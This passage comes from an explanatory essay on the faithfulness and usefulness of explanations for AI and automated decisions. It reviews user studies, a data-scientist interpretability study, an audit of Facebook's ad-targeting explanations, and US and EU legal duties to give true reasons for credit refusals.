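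Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could check an answer when it came with sources. When there was no explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Satisfaction also became a better indicator of correctness, since people were less often satisfied with a wrong answer than with a right one. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

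However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but did not open them. Some of that difference may be because more careful people open more links. All the sources were real and mostly accurate, so the experiment did not test what happens when a chatbot cites an irrelevant page or invents one.

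Explanations can also contain signs that they are wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it did not. As models get better at writing consistent text, users will lose this clue unless the answers improve too.

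Showing people arguments for and against an answer is another way to prompt doubt. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read such arguments accepted 46.9 per cent of wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, compared with 54.2 per cent for people who saw no explanation. That difference is about one standard error, so the study alone is weak support. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people over-relied on predictions less when they saw reasons a prediction might be wrong than when they saw ordinary supporting explanations. It proposes showing such reasons when a user's trust is high.

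Two-sided arguments can be useful without being faithful. In the calculus example, DeepSeek-R1's answer was correct, and the case against it listed mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 had not made but someone else might, such as getting a sign wrong. The list could still help a reader by suggesting what to check. People judged the answer correctly 64.0 per cent of the time when they found a two-sided argument helpful and 50.9 per cent of the time when they did not. The pattern for raw traces was the reverse.

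In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied explanations of where an answer came from. Their system wrote responses from documents it retrieved. For each of 30 questions, people compared a good response with a poorer one and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same two responses with explanations. Depending on the question, the explanations linked each response to its sources, indicated that it had none, or described how much of the topic it covered.

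People trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. All the explanations were true, and they plainly stated the weaknesses of the poorer response, for example that it could not be traced to any document. No group saw false explanations of the same kind, which might have been just as persuasive. Only 21 people made the 300 comparisons, and the six who completed every set of questions made 180 of them. Some participants ignored sources when a question was a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

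In another small study, explanations seemed to improve people's own answers. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 volunteers to work out how much one member of an online community trusted another, using a network of other members' trust ratings. Each volunteer saw 12 questions twice, once with a language model's reasoning and once without. The researchers hid the model's final answer. They report that the explanations raised accuracy by 28.97 per cent and confidence by 24.73 per cent.

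The reasoning steps may have made the final answer obvious even though it was hidden. The models were right about two thirds of the time on this kind of question, so volunteers could have improved just by copying them. Unlike Alufaisan and colleagues, the researchers did not show anyone the model's answer on its own. Volunteers may also have improved because they saw each question twice.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the explanations make the model's evaluation transparent, but they did not test whether the reasoning described how the model reached its answers.

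## Explanations in real use: professionals, commercial products and the legal duty to give true reasons

Most participants in the experiments so far spent little time with the system they were judging, and in many cases the system did not exist. People who build models for a living might use explanations more carefully, because they know how models go wrong. But *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) still described the effect of explanation tools on these professionals as poorly understood.

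### Data scientists who explained away the errors

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use interpretability tools to examine a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had set up six problems like those other data scientists had described in interviews.

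| Problem | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The researchers had changed the age of 10 per cent of high earners to 38, the average age | 4 |
| The data came from 1994, but a question asked about using the model today | 10 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary ranges | 3 |
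| A question asked how to improve the model from only 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem. Even so, participants noticed fewer than three of the six problems on average, while rating their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Because of the altered ages, the model had learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to earn a lot, and the charts showed a spike at that age. One participant remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that it made sense. The chart was faithful, since the model did favour people aged 38, but the participant took the spike as evidence about incomes instead of a sign that the model was faulty.

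The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same model and data. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the names of the facts rearranged so that the facts with the least influence on the model appeared to have the most. This made the explanations unfaithful and probably less plausible.

People who saw the rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable. Their confidence that the explanations were reasonable was not significantly lower, and they were about as likely to consider the model ready for use. With roughly 100 people in each half, the survey would usually have detected a moderate difference but could have missed a small one. The results suggest that people noticed something odd and blamed the model for a fault in the charts. Few people in either half mentioned any suspicion, and about two thirds of all participants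 rated the model as more ready than not.

Fewer than 6 per cent of participants could accurately say what the scores on any of the three kinds of chart represented, and about half had no correct idea. Their ratings of their own understanding were still of some use, correlating at 0.49 with how accurately they read values off the charts.

More experienced data scientists read the charts better and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues also report a "strong" negative correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations, but at −0.17 it is weak.

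A tool that is easier to use may produce better results. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten practitioners tried a purpose-built tool, and most answered questions about a model successfully despite struggling with some of the underlying statistics. Participants in both studies also worked on a model that someone else had prepared. A data scientist who knew where the data came from and was responsible for the model's mistakes might have examined the spike more closely.

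### Buying adverts to test the stated reason

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this?" next to an advert. A typical answer in 2017 named one characteristic that the advertiser wanted, such as an interest in electronic music, then added that there might be other reasons, including the user's age and location. Users could not check the answer because they did not know which characteristics the advertiser had chosen.

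Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, solved this problem by becoming advertisers. They wrote adverts suggesting holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, and chose which characteristics to target. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the adverts they saw and Facebook's explanations. To reach so few people, the researchers bid about three times Facebook's suggested price. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

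This design can test faithfulness in a commercial product because the researchers set the true reason and can compare it with the stated one. It resembles planting a hint in a question for a language model, but there is less doubt about whether the hint had an effect, because if an advertiser targets people who have two characteristics, only people with both see the advert. The researchers also didn't need access to Facebook's code.

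Andreou and colleagues called an explanation incorrect if it asserted a characteristic that the advertiser had not used, and misleading if everything it asserted was true but it also presented as possible a characteristic that the advertiser had not used. A complete explanation would list all of the user's characteristics that the advertiser had used.

Facebook's explanations were incomplete. In 79 campaigns that targeted two or three characteristics at once, Facebook never named more than one. When both characteristics were of the same type, such as two interests, it always named the more common one. For example, it would name video games, which interested 915 million users, and omit photography, which interested 659 million.

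This choice can make a true explanation nearly useless. If an advertiser targets people who have two characteristics, one shared by 90 per cent of users and the other by 1 per cent, Facebook would name the common one, even though the rare one excludes far more people. Andreou and colleagues warned that an advertiser could hide discriminatory targeting simply by adding a characteristic that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

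Some explanations were also misleading. In 65 campaigns the researchers chose no location, yet every explanation suggested that the advertiser might want to reach people living in a particular place, which was always the user's location. Andreou and colleagues thought Facebook added the location automatically, without intending to deceive anyone. When the researchers targeted a characteristic supplied by Acxiom, a company that collects and sells personal data, the explanation named Acxiom but not the characteristic.

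Only 14 volunteers received the researchers' adverts. That is enough to show that the explanations can fail, but not to estimate how often ordinary users get a misleading one. The audit also tested only whether Facebook accurately explained the advertiser's choices, not whether it accurately explained the auction that decides which eligible adverts a user sees.

The same audit would reveal less today, because Facebook's owner, Meta, now uses AI for more of the targeting. An advertiser who specifies only a broad audience does not know why a particular person saw the advert, so researchers can no longer check the explanations against their own targeting choices.

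### American lenders must give the actual reason

Wrong explanations can do more harm when they concern refused loans than when they concern adverts. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons lenders give must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. It must not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

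Lender A's false message about income therefore breaks the rule, no matter how many applicants find it satisfying. Replacing it with a true but uninformative statement, such as that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, would not comply either. America's Credit Unions, in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, quotes the regulation as treating that statement as insufficient.

The CFPB also describes an acceptable way to find the principal reasons. The lender compares the points an applicant received for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, and reports the largest shortfalls. Lender A's pass mark is 0.5, and the lowest-scoring people who pass have a favoured postcode and a low income. They get 0.9 points for postcode and 0 for income, while the refused applicant gets 0 for both:

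postcode shortfall = 0.9 − 0 = 0.9

income shortfall = 0 − 0 = 0

This method gives postcode as the only reason. The lender may instead compare the applicant with everyone who applied. If half of them have a favoured postcode and half have a high income, the shortfalls are 0.45 for postcode and 0.05 for income, so postcode still ranks first.

This works because each factor in lender A's model has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so the lender needs another method, such as Shapley values, to divide up the score. The CFPB accepts any method that gives substantially similar results, but when the factors have no separate points, it is unclear what the results should be similar to. Two lenders could use different reasonable methods on the same model and report different principal reasons.

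In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI may not choose reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms if those reasons are inaccurate or not specific enough. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty itself remained because it comes from the regulation, and the official comment still contained the wording about accuracy in August 2026.

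The CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a lender can comply fully by citing "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. An applicant who was told "postcode" would know what to challenge, but not which postcodes improve an applicant's chances.

A true reason is also less useful if the applicant has no grounds for a challenge. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has no longer included the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to apparently neutral policies that disproportionately harmed a protected group, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders may also use factors that look more respectable than a postcode but work in a similar way. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has warned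 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. "Rental history" might be a faithful reason for a denial without revealing that it serves as such a proxy.

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will also require banks to show customers all the data an AI used to refuse them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would help someone whose income the bank had recorded wrongly, but a list of data does not show which items mattered. Lenders A and B would both list postcode and income, though they refuse people for different reasons.

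### European rights to an explanation

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

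The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their personal data. The customer has to be able to understand which data the company used and how, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

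This goes further than the American rule, which requires lenders to disclose the factors but not how they affected the decision. Lender A would have to disclose that a favoured postcode would have led to an approval, and it could not honestly claim that a higher income would have done so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can ask the organisation using the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

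Article 86 sets no explicit standard of accuracy like the one in the American comment. An explanation that misdescribed the system's role would hardly be meaningful, but courts may have to decide how much detail and proof to require. An organisation could truthfully explain that a loan officer considered an AI's score without being able to say what produced the score.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, including the rule that defines which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on that definition, so a postponement could delay its practical effect too.

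None of these rules makes a false reason easy to detect. The audit of justifications across the Florida arrest records showed that even a statistically sound reason may have nothing to do with the decision.

### Explanations that seem fair

Researchers have also asked whether explanations make people feel that an automated decision treated someone fairly. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote short stories in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, for example. They compared four styles of explanation:

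- Input influence: how strongly each fact counted for or against the person.
- Sensitivity: how much a fact would have to change for the decision to be different.
- Case-based: a similar person from the past and what happened to them.
- Demographic: how often people of the same age, sex or other group got the better outcome.

In one of the stories, a driver called Sarah does not qualify for the cheapest insurance. The case-based explanation is that Claire, a previous customer with similar habits, had an accident the following year. The sensitivity explanation is that Sarah would have qualified if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night.

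In the first of two online experiments, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation or no explanations. The style made little difference to how fair they thought the process was or whether they thought the person deserved the outcome. The main exception was in the loan decisions, where style significantly affected how appropriate people found the factors. The published tests compare the four styles only with one another, so they do not show whether any explanation seemed fairer than none.

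In the second experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person. This time the style had a significant effect on perceived fairness for both loans and insurance. Case-based explanations were rated least fair, most consistently when compared with sensitivity explanations. Comments from an earlier laboratory study with 19 people suggest why. One participant objected that a past employee's poor performance did not mean a similar employee would perform badly, but approved of a loan refusal that included what would have changed the decision.

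Binns and colleagues said they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic, and they did not take their explanations from real models. They studied whether people find a decision fair, while the American rule and the Court's ruling concern what the lender or credit-rating company actually did. These two concerns can conflict, because some models decide by finding the most similar past cases. A case-based explanation would be the most direct account of such a model's decision, but people might think it the least fair.

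The sensitivity style of explanation did well with participants, and the EU Court suggested that it might be sufficient. A regulator can also test such an explanation by making the stated change and running the model again. But a lender may still choose to mention a false or unhelpful change. Lender A's applicants might well think "You would have been approved with a higher income" is fair, even though a single run of the model would show that it is false.
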